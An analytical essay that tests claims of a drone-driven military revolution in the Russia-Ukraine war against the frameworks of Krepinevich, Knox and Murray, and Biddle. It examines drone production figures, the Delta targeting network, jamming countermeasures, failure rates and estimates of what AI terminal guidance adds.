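# Are drones and autonomy in the Russia-Ukraine war a military revolution?

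## Two standards for judging a military revolution

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and small drones have since become a main weapon of both armies. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) cites reports that Ukraine made and used 4 million drones in 2025, the vast majority of them first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its onboard camera, usually straight into the target, which destroys the drone too. These drones are small and cheap, some costing as little as $500. *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution* (Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth, 2026) calls electronic warfare the most serious threat to them. Electronic warfare jams or deceives the radio and satellite signals that drones and other systems depend on. Drones and the weapons they direct have created a kill zone, a belt on both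 sides of the front where the enemy is likely to see and strike anything that moves.

Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, sees the changes in the war as a revolution in military affairs, and Hoffman and colleagues see something larger. Greenwood, a retired US Marine colonel, sees evolution in *What Military Revolution?* They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement is about standards. Greenwood looks for a decisive advantage over the enemy, and observes that neither army has broken through the other's layered defences and kept advancing. Zagorodnyuk asks whether established doctrine still produces the results that commanders expect, and finds that it increasingly does not. Both could be right about the battlefield and still disagree about whether to call it a revolution. Artificial intelligence complicates the argument further, because people speak of a "drone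 revolution" whether a human pilot or onboard software is steering. Even Zagorodnyuk describes the role of autonomy as growing but uneven.

Two standards recur in the debate. Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, asks whether several kinds of change have combined to make armed forces dramatically more effective. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, asks whether new weapons have overturned the methods armies have used since 1918 to survive modern firepower.

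### Krepinevich's four elements

Krepinevich's standard comes from a Pentagon study. In the late 1970s Soviet theorists started to argue that precise long-range weapons, combined with sensors and computers, were about to transform war. In 1991 Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, asked Krepinevich, then his military assistant, to find out whether they were right. The study circulated in July 1992. The published edition, *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002), recounts this history and explains that the term "military-technical revolution" gave way to "revolution in military affairs", or RMA, largely because some readers equated the revolution with its technology. Krepinevich later settled on a third name for the same idea, "military revolution".

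Greenwood and others quote the definition in Krepinevich's *Cavalry to Computer* (1994), an essay in the magazine *The National Interest*. By this definition, a military revolution occurs when armed forces build new technologies into a significant number of their systems and combine them with new operational concepts and forms of organisation, fundamentally changing the character and conduct of conflict. The definition has four elements, all of which Krepinevich considers necessary: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation.

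Armoured warfare between the world wars shows how the elements differ. The technological changes were internal combustion engines, better aircraft design and radio. Systems development, which means turning such technologies into equipment that works in the field and works together, took longer. At Cambrai, in November 1917, the British sent nearly 500 tanks forward with aircraft in support and tried to coordinate the attack by wireless. According to Krepinevich in *The National Interest*, they broke the German line on a 12-kilometre front within hours. But tanks broke down, aircraft could carry few bombs, the wireless sets were unreliable and short-ranged, and British commanders had made no plans to exploit such a quick success.

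By 1940 both France and Germany had much better equipment, but they differed in operational innovation. The Germans massed armour and supporting aircraft to break through the main line of defence, which let the ordinary infantry and artillery behind them fight more effectively. According to Krepinevich, the French had prepared to use their own tanks, aircraft and radios to fight as they had in the First World War, only more efficiently. He concludes that adding new systems to old doctrine brings only marginal gains.

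Britain failed at organisational adaptation. It had pioneered the tank, had some of the best-known theorists of mechanised war, and set up an independent tank corps to test ideas, but it did not reorganise the army around those ideas. Krepinevich attributes this at least partly to strategy. After the losses of 1914–18, British leaders hoped to avoid sending a large army to the Continent, whereas Germany could not avoid preparing for a land war there. The Treaty of Versailles had also stripped the Germans of tanks and aircraft, so they had no large stock of old equipment to plan around. Adaptation need not reach a whole army. Krepinevich counts the German case as a revolution even though most German divisions in 1940 were not armoured.

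### The effectiveness condition

The definition also requires the four elements together to produce a dramatic rise in combat potential and military effectiveness. Writers who use the elements as a checklist can easily overlook this requirement. Krepinevich describes the rise as "often an order of magnitude or greater". The baseline in the 1992 study is similar forces of the previous 10 to 20 years. The word "often" makes tenfold a guide to scale and not a strict threshold, but the rise must still be well above ordinary improvement. It does not have to be fast, since Krepinevich counts the change from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships, which took about half a century.

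An army can have all four elements and still fall short of a military revolution. Suppose that an army's artillery destroys 100 targets a week until a shortage of shells cuts the figure to 25. The army buys drones, links them to its command network, devises new tactics and raises new units to fly them, and the weekly figure climbs to 110. The army is then only a tenth more effective than before the shortage. The example is invented but plausible. A specialist interviewed by Hoffman and colleagues said that Ukrainian soldiers turned to FPV drones to offset a Russian advantage in artillery of at least four to one. Countermeasures such as jamming and dispersal can also keep the overall gain small by cancelling most of what a new weapon added.

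A victory does not amount to a military revolution if the elements are missing. The US-led coalition crushed Iraq's army in 1991, but Krepinevich argued in *The National Interest* that the campaign did not meet the historical criteria. American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or created major new organisations, and they had dropped roughly as many laser-guided bombs over Southeast Asia in 1972 as they did in the Gulf War. He saw the war, like the 1917 battle of Cambrai, as an early glimpse of a revolution that was still incomplete.

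The condition is hard to apply, partly because Krepinevich believes that a revolution changes the measure of effectiveness. Between the wars, the US Navy judged its aircraft carriers by how many flights they could launch, while the Royal Navy judged its carriers by navigation and by how well they warned battleships. An assessor using the British measures would have missed most of what carriers later did in the Pacific.

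The two standards also differ in what they compare an army with. Greenwood requires a gain relative to a specific adversary, and argues that imitation and countermeasures soon erode such a gain. By that rule, a long stalemate counts heavily against a revolution. Krepinevich is more permissive, holding that the American and Japanese navies both made tremendous gains from carrier aviation, although neither achieved the dominance that Germany enjoyed on land from 1939 to 1942. For him, the useful comparison is between a fleet of 1942 and a fleet of 1916, so a stalemate between two armies that transformed themselves at the same pace would not disprove a revolution. This reading fits Krepinevich's definition better than Greenwood's reading does, but the definition does not specify how much of the gain must survive once the enemy has adapted.

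### The larger revolutions of Knox and Murray

In *The Dynamics of Military Revolution* (2001), the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray reserve "military revolution" for rarer changes that remake states and societies as well as armies. Hoffman and colleagues list Knox and Murray's five cases: the modern state and its standing military institutions in the seventeenth century, the French Revolution with its mass conscription, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War, and the arrival of nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Knox and Murray class changes confined to the military sphere as revolutions in military affairs (RMAs), several of which accompanied each of the five military revolutions.

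Krepinevich's "military revolution" is roughly what Knox and Murray call a revolution in military affairs (RMA). He counts as many as ten since the fourteenth century, including the displacement of heavy cavalry by archers and pikemen. Knox and Murray reserve "military revolution" for a larger kind of change, which need not involve a new weapon. French conscription in the 1790s, for example, tripled the size of the army in less than a year, as Greenwood notes. Krepinevich's four elements all concern armed forces and their equipment, so finding all four in Ukraine, along with the gain in effectiveness, would establish an RMA but not a society-wide military revolution. That would require evidence about how states raise soldiers, pay for war and organise their industry.

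### Biddle's modern system

In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle instead asks why some armies win land battles and others lose them. He judges success by ground taken or held, losses inflicted and suffered, and time. His answer is force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses what it has. He argues that by 1914 firepower had already made it suicidal to move large bodies of troops in the open, and that later weapons mostly extended the distance over which exposed troops could be killed. The armies of 1917–18 worked out a set of methods for operating under such firepower, and Biddle calls these methods the modern system.

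At the tactical level the methods are cover, concealment, dispersion, suppression, independent manoeuvre by small units, and combined arms. A platoon crossing a few hundred metres of ground under enemy guns uses banks and ditches as cover from bullets and fragments, and smoke or foliage to conceal itself from the gunners. The soldiers spread out so that a shell that would have killed ten kills one or two. Spread-out soldiers cannot advance in a single line at an officer's command, so small groups pick their own routes from one piece of shelter to the next. Some open ground always remains, and while the platoon crosses it, other troops suppress the defenders by firing at them to keep their heads down for the seconds the crossing takes. Combined arms adds weapons with different weaknesses. Tanks destroy the machine guns that stop infantry, infantry hunt the hidden teams that kill tanks, and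 a defender who takes shelter from one weapon tends to become vulnerable to another.

At the operational level, which covers whole sectors of a front, Biddle names depth, reserves and differential concentration. A defender who arranges positions many kilometres deep has few soldiers under the opening bombardment, and an attacker who breaks the first line still faces fire from the next. Reserves wait out of reach until the direction of the attack is clear. Differential concentration means thinning most of the front to be strong at one chosen place, so only a fraction of the army has to risk massing.

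Biddle's reasons for ranking these methods above weapons are partly empirical. He reports that the standard measures of material strength predict the results of wars no better than a coin toss. Before the 1991 Gulf War, every prominent forecast of American casualties was too high by more than a factor of two, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten. Iraq had a well-equipped army but used it badly, whereas North Vietnam in 1965–72 used a poorly equipped army well. Opinion about particular weapons has also swung widely. Losses in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war persuaded many observers that guided missiles had made the tank obsolete, but by the mid-1990s the American M1 looked invincible. A review of the book reproduced by Princeton University Press notes that Biddle supports his case with a formal model as well as studies of actual battles.

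Biddle argues that some armies have not adopted the modern system, despite its advantages, because it is extremely complex and politically difficult. It requires junior leaders who act on their own judgement, which some governments have reason to fear, and a defence in depth may mean giving up territory before winning it back.

Biddle's argument predicts that as weapons become deadlier, exposed troops suffer increasingly severe losses, while results between two armies that have both mastered the modern system change surprisingly little. His model is far more elaborate, but a simple example with invented figures shows the pattern. Suppose a given weight of fire kills one in ten of the soldiers exposed to it. An army that leaves 80 of every 100 soldiers exposed loses 8 of them, and an army that leaves 5 exposed loses, on average, half of one. If new weapons kill five in ten, the first army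 loses 40. The second would lose 2.5, but if it responds by leaving only 2 soldiers exposed, it loses 1.

Zagorodnyuk writes that in a genuine revolution, forces that cling to old concepts become "decisively noncompetitive". This test looks less conclusive because Biddle expects the same fate for any army that fails to limit its exposure to enemy fire, whether in 1916 or 2026, and does not consider that a revolution. Destroyed armoured columns are therefore weak evidence for either side until someone establishes how exposed the columns were as they moved.

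### What would count as evidence in Ukraine

| Standard | Evidence for a revolution | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Krepinevich's four elements | New technology across many linked systems, with new operating concepts and with units rebuilt around them | Drones that serve older methods, as spotters or as a replacement for shells, in otherwise unchanged units |
| Effectiveness condition | Forces that can do several times what similar forces could do 10 to 20 years earlier | Gains that only make up for a shortage, or that disappear once the enemy adapts |
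| Knox and Murray's society-wide revolution | Lasting changes in how states recruit, tax and produce for war | Changes confined to the armed forces |
| Biddle's modern system | Crippling losses and failed attacks even among troops who use cover, dispersion, suppression and combined arms well | Crippling losses mainly among exposed troops, while skilled forces survive and advance much as in earlier wars |

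The standards can give opposite answers about the same events. Two armies might reorganise around drones and become far more destructive than their predecessors, while the front moved about as far and about as many people died as in earlier wars between capable opponents. The changes in the armies would satisfy Krepinevich, but Biddle would expect the similar results. Krepinevich's cases also include war at sea and long-range bombardment, whereas Biddle's theory covers only land battle, so drone attacks on warships or oil refineries cannot confirm or refute it.

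The share of casualties that drones inflict, perhaps the most quoted kind of statistic from this war, is ambiguous under both standards. A drone may kill a soldier whom a shell would otherwise have killed, in which case the army has changed its weapon without becoming more effective. The harder problem in testing Biddle's theory, which he applied to Ukraine in 2023, is judging a unit's exposure separately from its losses. If an analyst infers that a unit was careless because it was destroyed, the theory becomes impossible to refute. A fair test needs evidence of how the unit dispersed, hid and moved before the drones found it.

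## Krepinevich's four elements applied to the drone war

### Technological change

Greenwood points out that pilotless aircraft date from 1917, and Zagorodnyuk accepts that today's weapons grew out of the guided munitions of the 1990s. The biggest change is in price. Western armies bought accurate, expensive weapons and expected their accuracy to make up for their small numbers. Russia and Ukraine now have what Zagorodnyuk calls affordable precise mass, meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in very large numbers. Hoffman and colleagues cite a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs $1,600 and brings down Russian reconnaissance drones worth about $70,000.

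Ukraine made 4 million drones in 2025, and output has risen steeply since. In July 2026 President Zelensky put production at 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones that year, not counting bombers, interceptors and fixed-wing types (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The two figures roughly agree, though neither is audited. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. These deliveries are a poorer guide to output, because they can grow faster than production if the agency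 takes over purchases that units and volunteers used to make.

Russia has also expanded its drone supply. RBC-Ukraine cites Ukrainian intelligence that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, and a Ukrainian General Staff estimate that this year's total would exceed last year's by 3 million. In Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), a Russian state media report, a deputy defence minister says that deliveries to the army have more than doubled. According to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026), Ukrainian military intelligence also reports a Russian order for more than 100,000 drones this year, which it sees as a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences.

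The main objection is that most small drones fail. Greenwood cites a finding by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones did not reach their targets in 2024. Those that arrive may do little damage. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the war at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the podcast ChinaTalk in autumn 2025 that a Ukrainian brigade had needed more than 60 FPV drones to deal with two heavily screened Russian tanks, and that the first tank stopped only because its gearbox blew up. But at $500 a drone and the failure rates Greenwood cites, each drone that arrives costs $1,250 to $2,500, which is still very little for a guided weapon. Krepinevich treated the tanks at Cambrai as the start of a change even though they were unreliable. This element is the easiest of the four to grant.

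### Systems development

The second element in Krepinevich's 1992 study is technologies working together across networks of systems. Hoffman and colleagues mostly list individual weapons for this element, such as Russia's Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones and drones that lie in wait beside roads. Ukraine's Delta software fits much better because it puts reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic intelligence and individual soldiers onto one shared map.

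Delta saves time by removing handovers. A Modern War Institute at West Point article, written by someone who saw Delta in use while working with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, compares it with the US Army's usual procedure. In the US procedure, an intelligence section checks a sensor's report, a headquarters ranks it, and a cell picks a weapon before the order comes back down. Meanwhile, a vehicle can drive into cover. In Delta, one unit's drone can find the vehicle, an analyst elsewhere can identify it from live video, and the unit responsible for that ground can attack it. Zagorodnyuk writes that the time from detection to attack has fallen to minutes and sometimes seconds.

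Official figures suggest fast growth. When Ukraine ordered Delta into use at every level of command in August 2025, the system was helping to target more than 2,000 enemy assets a day, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*. In June 2026 troops entered more than 200,000 drone hits, or over 6,600 a day, according to a ministry statement carried in *Over 6,600 enemy targets hit daily in DELTA combat system*. Part of that rise is probably better record-keeping. Hoffman and colleagues quote the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, who had already claimed more than 160,000 drone strikes on targets for March and April 2025, or about 80,000 a month. From that baseline, monthly hits rose by a factor of about two and a half. Annual drone output grew by about the same factor between 2025 and 2026, so a larger supply of drones could account for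 most of the increase even if individual drones became no more effective.

Delta is only part of the network. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a separate system called Kropyva that first became popular with artillery units and exchanges data with Delta. Lee has seen Discord and Google Meet open in command posts, and says that Russian troops often use Telegram to get around their own communication problems. This mix of systems is untidy, but on the Ukrainian side at least, it links many sensors to many weapons.

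### Operational innovation

In the spring of 2026, on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, Lee described a Ukrainian front held more by drone teams than by infantry. Ukraine has on average about five or six infantry soldiers per kilometre, in positions that may be 500 metres or a kilometre apart. Commanders often tell them not to shoot unless Russian soldiers come within 20 or 30 metres, because gunfire reveals the position to the drone that follows the Russians. The infantry report what they see, and drone crews do most of the killing. Large drones bring the infantry nearly all their food, water and ammunition. The head surgeon of the corps holding the Pokrovsk sector told Lee that only about 2% of his casualties came from small arms. In an attack, four drone teams may support four to eight soldiers, so the operators outnumber the infantry by two or three to one.

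Russian methods have changed as well. Firsov recalls assault groups of 30 to 50 soldiers early in the war. He now sees two to four at a time, trying to slip between Ukrainian positions.

Ukraine has also begun regularly striking targets 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, where Russia keeps its supply hubs, command posts, air defences and reserves. Its main weapon at these distances was long the American HIMARS rocket launcher, which became less effective as Russian forces learned to shoot down or jam the rockets. Lee describes a large increase over the preceding six months in cheaper drones built for the task. One type carries a 100-kilogram warhead. Another costs less than $5,000 and attacks trucks 50 to 100 kilometres from the front. Russian forces have started to move their fuel stores further back.

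Zagorodnyuk argues that drones can keep up pressure on supply lines without first winning control of the air, which Western doctrine normally assumes. This is his answer to the objection that attacking supply lines is nothing new, and he notes that NATO doctrine has long emphasised it. Without that difference, a sceptic could say that drones are just a cheaper tool for an old task, and compare their use to the French army of 1940, which fitted new weapons to old methods.

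Holding a thin infantry line with drones is a new way to organise a defence, and it is probably better evidence for this element than the deeper strikes. Ukraine adopted the method partly because it lacked soldiers, and no brigade that Lee has spoken to thinks it has enough infantry. That shortage need not disqualify the change, because Krepinevich does not ask why an army changed its methods, and the Germans he describes also innovated under constraint.

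### Organisational adaptation

In September 2024 Ukraine set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch, equal in rank to its Special Operations Forces. By November the defence ministry had approved more than 30 schools for drone operators, according to Hoffman and colleagues. Ukraine's new army corps, which each control about five brigades, are trying to form drone regiments for deeper strikes so that the brigades can concentrate on the front.

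Much of the change in Ukraine's military has started in individual units. Zagorodnyuk describes units that run their own repair shops, stock components and make equipment on a small scale. Some have informal research teams, and useful modifications spread through personal contacts and messaging apps before any central office adopts them. Russia relies more on central direction. Like Ukraine, it is creating an unmanned force. Its Rubicon Center develops drones and had at least eight or nine combat detachments in Ukraine by autumn 2025. Lee considers Rubicon very effective at spreading lessons from one part of the front to another.

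The two armies also differ in how they decide who gets drones. Many Ukrainian units first bought theirs with donations, and nine of the ten specialists whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed thought crowdfunding had helped. One said it favoured units with English speakers and a social media following. Ukraine now appears to be tying support to results. Since early 2026 a Delta module has replaced paper reports on drone missions, and Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, calls the system a transparent mechanism for supporting the units that carry out missions. Allotting supplies by confirmed hits would send drones to the crews who use them best, but it would also reward crews for choosing easy targets and exaggerating their hits. This is another reason to treat the hit totals with caution. In Russia, Rubicon has priority for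 funding and personnel.

The reorganisation is incomplete and causes friction. Teams from the Unmanned Systems Forces answer to their own branch rather than to the commander of the corps in whose area they fight, and the corps vary widely in quality. Even so, by Zagorodnyuk's count, drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's force. Krepinevich accepted partial change in the German army of 1940, so the fourth element looks present in Ukraine and at least well advanced in Russia.

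### From an RMA to a society-wide revolution

Hoffman and colleagues also find all four elements and conclude that drone warfare is both an RMA and a military revolution in the larger sense. They reviewed published work and, between March and July 2025, interviewed ten specialists, some of them recommended by other interviewees. The ten include American, British and Swedish military personnel, a journalist and several researchers, but none is listed as serving in the Russian or Ukrainian army. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small sample of Western military thinking. The interviews can show what informed outsiders believe about drones but do not measure how much more effective an army has become.

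Their larger conclusion does not follow, because they use Krepinevich's purely military elements to test for the kind of revolution Knox and Murray describe. The two ideas share a name, so meeting Krepinevich's standard can look like meeting Knox and Murray's, which is harder to meet.

Hoffman and colleagues include some material on society. They describe volunteers, charities, private firms and drone schools working closely with the army, and civilians paying directly for weapons. But a country fighting for survival usually draws its civilians and industry into the war effort, and they do not show that any of these arrangements will outlast the war.

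### Zagorodnyuk and Greenwood

Zagorodnyuk makes the narrower claim of a revolution in military affairs (RMA), based more on doctrine than on any weapon. Western armies expect their ground forces to be able to move once they control the air. In Ukraine, he argues, the air has split into layers. An air force may keep enemy jets away and still fail to stop thousands of small drones flying a few dozen metres above the ground, so winning the upper layer no longer protects troops who mass for an attack. He rejects the view that drones are a poor country's substitute for an air force, but accepts that Ukraine adopted them because it lacked one. Revishvili (2026), in *How Russia Sees the Drone War in Ukraine*, reports that the Moscow analyst Ruslan Pukhov also writes of a coming RMA, so the idea is not confined to Ukraine's supporters.

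Greenwood had started from much the same definition but reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier, in the February 2026 issue of the Marine Corps Association's *Gazette*. Greenwood uses earlier wars to show how enemies blunt an advantage they cannot copy. The Viet Cong dug tunnels to counter American air power, and insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan used homemade bombs against better-armed American forces. Both armies in Ukraine have copied and countered each other's drones so quickly that Greenwood calls the war a revolution in adaptation.

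That describes the war well, but it counts against an RMA only if the gain must be relative to a specific adversary, as Greenwood requires. In a footnote, he credits that condition to a 1994 article other than Krepinevich's.

Mandle, writing for the US Army War College, raises an objection that does not depend on this condition. He regards drones as an evolution within a larger information revolution. Krepinevich could partly agree, since he saw the 1991 Gulf War as an early glimpse of a revolution in precise, networked weapons. On that view, the war in Ukraine may be a later stage of the same revolution, which would cast doubt on the word "new" in Zagorodnyuk's title.

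### What the 80% figure measures

Supporters of an RMA often rely on a single statistic to show effectiveness, that drones cause about 80% of casualties. Lee tried to check this figure on a visit to the front in summer 2025 by asking more than 15 battalion and brigade commanders, or their intelligence officers, what share of current casualties drones caused. The most common answer was 80%, and answers ranged from 75% to 95%. He considers 80% a good estimate for both sides, but warns against statistics that lack a clear source because they anchor people's ideas of modern war. His respondents do not see some casualties, such as Russians killed by rockets far behind the front. Senior Ukrainian officials also quote 80%, so some officers may have been repeating a familiar number.

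Artillery plays a part in many of the deaths attributed to drones, because counts by weapon record only the one that struck last. Shells strip the trees from a line where soldiers are hiding, and a drone then drops a grenade on the exposed men. Russian infantry avoid open fields, and artillery helps to push them onto routes that drones have mined. Drones also find targets for the guns.

Drones' share of casualties also depends on the targets. When Russian soldiers advance one or two at a time, drones kill them more efficiently than shells do. Against the larger North Korean attacks in Russia's Kursk region, Ukrainian artillery inflicted heavy losses once it could fire freely. Lee expects that in a large conventional war, artillery would again cause the most casualties, at least at first.

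One brigade commander told Lee that artillery had caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023 and that drones now caused 80%. That is a large shift, but the percentages don't show whether the brigade inflicts more casualties than before. Suppose, with invented totals, that it inflicted 100 a month in 2023. If it now inflicts 50, drones cause 40 of them and the brigade is half as deadly as it was. If it now inflicts 300, drones cause 240 and the brigade is three times as deadly.

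Zagorodnyuk makes a more telling comparison, saying that drone units have 20% of the personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. That makes them more than 16 times as deadly per soldier as the rest of the force. But the rest includes drivers, medics and infantry with orders not to shoot, as well as the gunners who force Russian soldiers out of cover, so the ratio shows how Ukraine divides its labour. Krepinevich's effectiveness condition requires comparing the whole force with a similar earlier one, and neither the casualty share nor Delta's count of hits does that.

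### Whether a revolution must favour one side

Like Greenwood, Hundley links revolution to advantage. In the RAND study *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, he holds that technology-driven RMAs favour the first nation to develop and use them. If a revolution requires such an advantage, the term hardly fits a war in which both armies adopt the same weapons within months of each other.

Krepinevich's definition refers only to the effectiveness "of armed forces", and one of his historical cases fits Ukraine rather well. He counts the railways, telegraphs and rifled weapons of the mid-nineteenth century as a revolution in land warfare, and uses the American Civil War to illustrate it. Both sides had the new technology, and both at first sent men forward in the old formations but eventually learned to dig in. By 1864 the fighting looked more like the Western Front than like the war's early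 battles. He also counts the low, thick-walled fortresses of the sixteenth century as a revolution, although they strengthened the defender. By his account, the present change could therefore be a revolution even if it favours defence, as Zagorodnyuk thinks it does.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, likewise argues that cheap drones have transformed war, and attributes the change partly to the Red Queen effect, in which rivals must keep improving to hold their relative position. But if both sides have undergone a revolution at once, the effectiveness condition is harder to test. If each army becomes five times better at finding and hitting soldiers, but exposes only a fifth as many of its own, losses may not change. Krepinevich's condition covers both "combat potential and military effectiveness", and in such a war combat potential would have risen greatly with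 little change in results.

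## Electronic warfare, software updates and how much is autonomous

### Jamming and the answers to it

Much of the two sides' adaptation to each other concerns the radio link between a drone and its pilot. An ordinary FPV drone needs that link until the last moments of its flight, and a hill, a tall building or flying too low can break it. A jammer breaks it deliberately by broadcasting noise that drowns out the pilot's signal. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes two Russian approaches. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones disrupt drones over much wider areas.

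Jamming also disrupts an army's own drones. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he recounts that Ukrainian jammers sometimes grounded his team for hours. Infantry with small jammers often switched them on when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was.

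One answer to jamming is to change frequency. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine a drone that used fixed frequencies because it had designed the aircraft to US military requirements from the early 2010s. Russian jamming shortened the drone's range and damaged the company's reputation, and Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while they worked on a more resistant model. Jajcay writes that frequency hopping was only starting to appear on cheap FPV drones, and that as many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of channels.

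A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands one way and video the other, so there is no radio signal to jam. At a May 2025 event, recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Bondar said that the main function of AI on these drones was to overcome jamming and deception, and called the cable a "much simpler solution". Anyone who credits AI with overcoming Russian jamming therefore has to separate its contribution from that of the cable, which works without AI.

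The cable can snag, it prevents the drone from circling or doubling back, and its weight reduces the payload. Jajcay reports that 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, and that several pilots he spoke to resisted using it.

Terminal guidance, unlike cable, uses AI to counter jamming. Onboard software steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target that a human has chosen, so the drone can keep going after a local jammer has cut the link. Neither software nor cable helps much against physical barriers. Both armies hang nets over roads and fit screens to vehicles, including the two tanks on which a Ukrainian brigade used more than 60 drones.

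Interceptor drones attack other drones in the air. Ukraine developed them to attack Russian reconnaissance drones, according to Samuel Bendett, a specialist in Russian military technology who spoke at the same event as Bondar. Ukraine now also uses them against the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at its cities. Russia has fitted some Shaheds with jet engines, which make them harder to catch. By September 2026, Ukraine was bringing down 55% of Russia's jet drones with interceptors and other defenses (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). President Zelensky said that Russia planned to spend heavily on more jet drones in 2027.

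### How long an advantage lasts

Bendett estimated that the time needed to develop and test a new system had fallen from years to weeks, or at most several months. Bondar likewise wrote in a report for CSIS that an enemy can copy a hardware design within weeks. Both estimates describe how soon a response can appear. An advantage lasts longer if the response then has to reach hundreds of units, or if no cheap response exists. Fibre-optic drones, for example, have stayed immune to jamming for well over a year, so the enemy has to stop them physically.

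AI guidance developed more slowly than those estimates suggest. Ukrainian developers took it up in mid-2023, but *The Tech Took Years To Get Here* (2026), an article in journalist David Axe's newsletter Trench Art, describes it as only beginning to shape the battlefield in May 2026, nearly three years later.

Once the software works, updating it is much quicker. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models will run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them when Russian forces change their decoys or camouflage. Bondar reports that the range at which such software recognises a target grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Fitting the software to a new type of drone takes longer, and one company needed between several weeks and a month for each type.

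Ukrainian firms also encrypt their software, and Bondar expected this to preserve their lead by making the software hard for Russia to copy. But Russia could still write its own, and two months after her report appeared, it was flying dozens of AI-equipped V2U attack drones a day.

### How often FPV drones fail

The 60 to 80% failure rate that Greenwood cites for Ukrainian FPV drones in 2024 comes from *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (February 2025), by Watling and Reynolds. They visited five brigades and some assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and describe the result as field notes, "not an academic study". The range is based on informed testimony from part of the front and is now about two years old.

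Jajcay's team hit the intended target and detonated the warhead on 43% of its sorties, by his own count. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31%. On about 10%, the drone reached the target but the warhead failed to explode. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about caused about 3% to fail, and interference from other drones caused at least another 3% to fail. If the count includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or interference, the success rate falls to between 20% and 30%.

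Jajcay's figures give a failure rate of 57% or 70 to 80%, depending on what counts as an attempt. Watling and Reynolds's range is compatible with the higher figure and slightly above the lower one. Jajcay's figures come from a single team in one of the hardest sectors. The team mostly attacked targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone, had already hit, so even a successful sortie often added little.

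His breakdown also allows a rough estimate of how much overcoming jamming would help. If the 31% of sorties lost to enemy jamming had succeeded as often as the rest, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. Removing friendly jamming and interference too would have raised it to about 68%. A cable could produce most of that gain, minus any sorties lost to snags. To do better than a cable, AI guidance would also have to correct the pilots' mistakes, and it could not fix a faulty warhead.

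The figures for 2026 concern other kinds of drone, so they cannot update the FPV figures from 2024 and 2025. RFE/RL's *86% БпЛА долетают до цели* reports that 86% of Ukrainian drones reach their targets in mid-range strikes. Ракурс's *Меньше 10% украинских БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP* cites analysts who told the Associated Press that fewer than 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones and missiles get through Russian defences. With rates this far apart, a single success rate for "drones" would be misleading.

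### What AI guidance adds

According to the most widely repeated estimate of AI's benefit, from Bondar's 2025 report, autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several people at different Ukrainian military organisations and companies confirmed those figures to her, but some worked for firms that make the technology, and none of the figures come from a controlled comparison. A "hit" means a strike within a reasonable radius, so a drone using the software will probably reach a tank but may not strike where the armour is weakest. The size of the gain also depends on the low starting point, as operators told her that highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50% of the time.

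The report also says that AI makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but its own figures imply a rise of between fourfold (from 20% to 80%) and sevenfold (from 10% to 70%). Breaking Defense (2025) used the three-to-fourfold figure and still overestimated the total effect. It reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, and concluded that killing power would easily rise twelvefold. But Ukraine had already bought nearly 2 million drones in 2024. If half of a similar number became three or four times as likely to hit, total hits would rise by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

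With a higher success rate, a crew still needs far fewer drones. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* drones hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 20% success rate, ten drones give an 89% chance, so a crew needs eleven to reach 90%. At 75%, two drones give a 94% chance. Bondar's interviews suggest a similar reduction, with one or two AI-guided drones often doing a job that used to take eight or nine.

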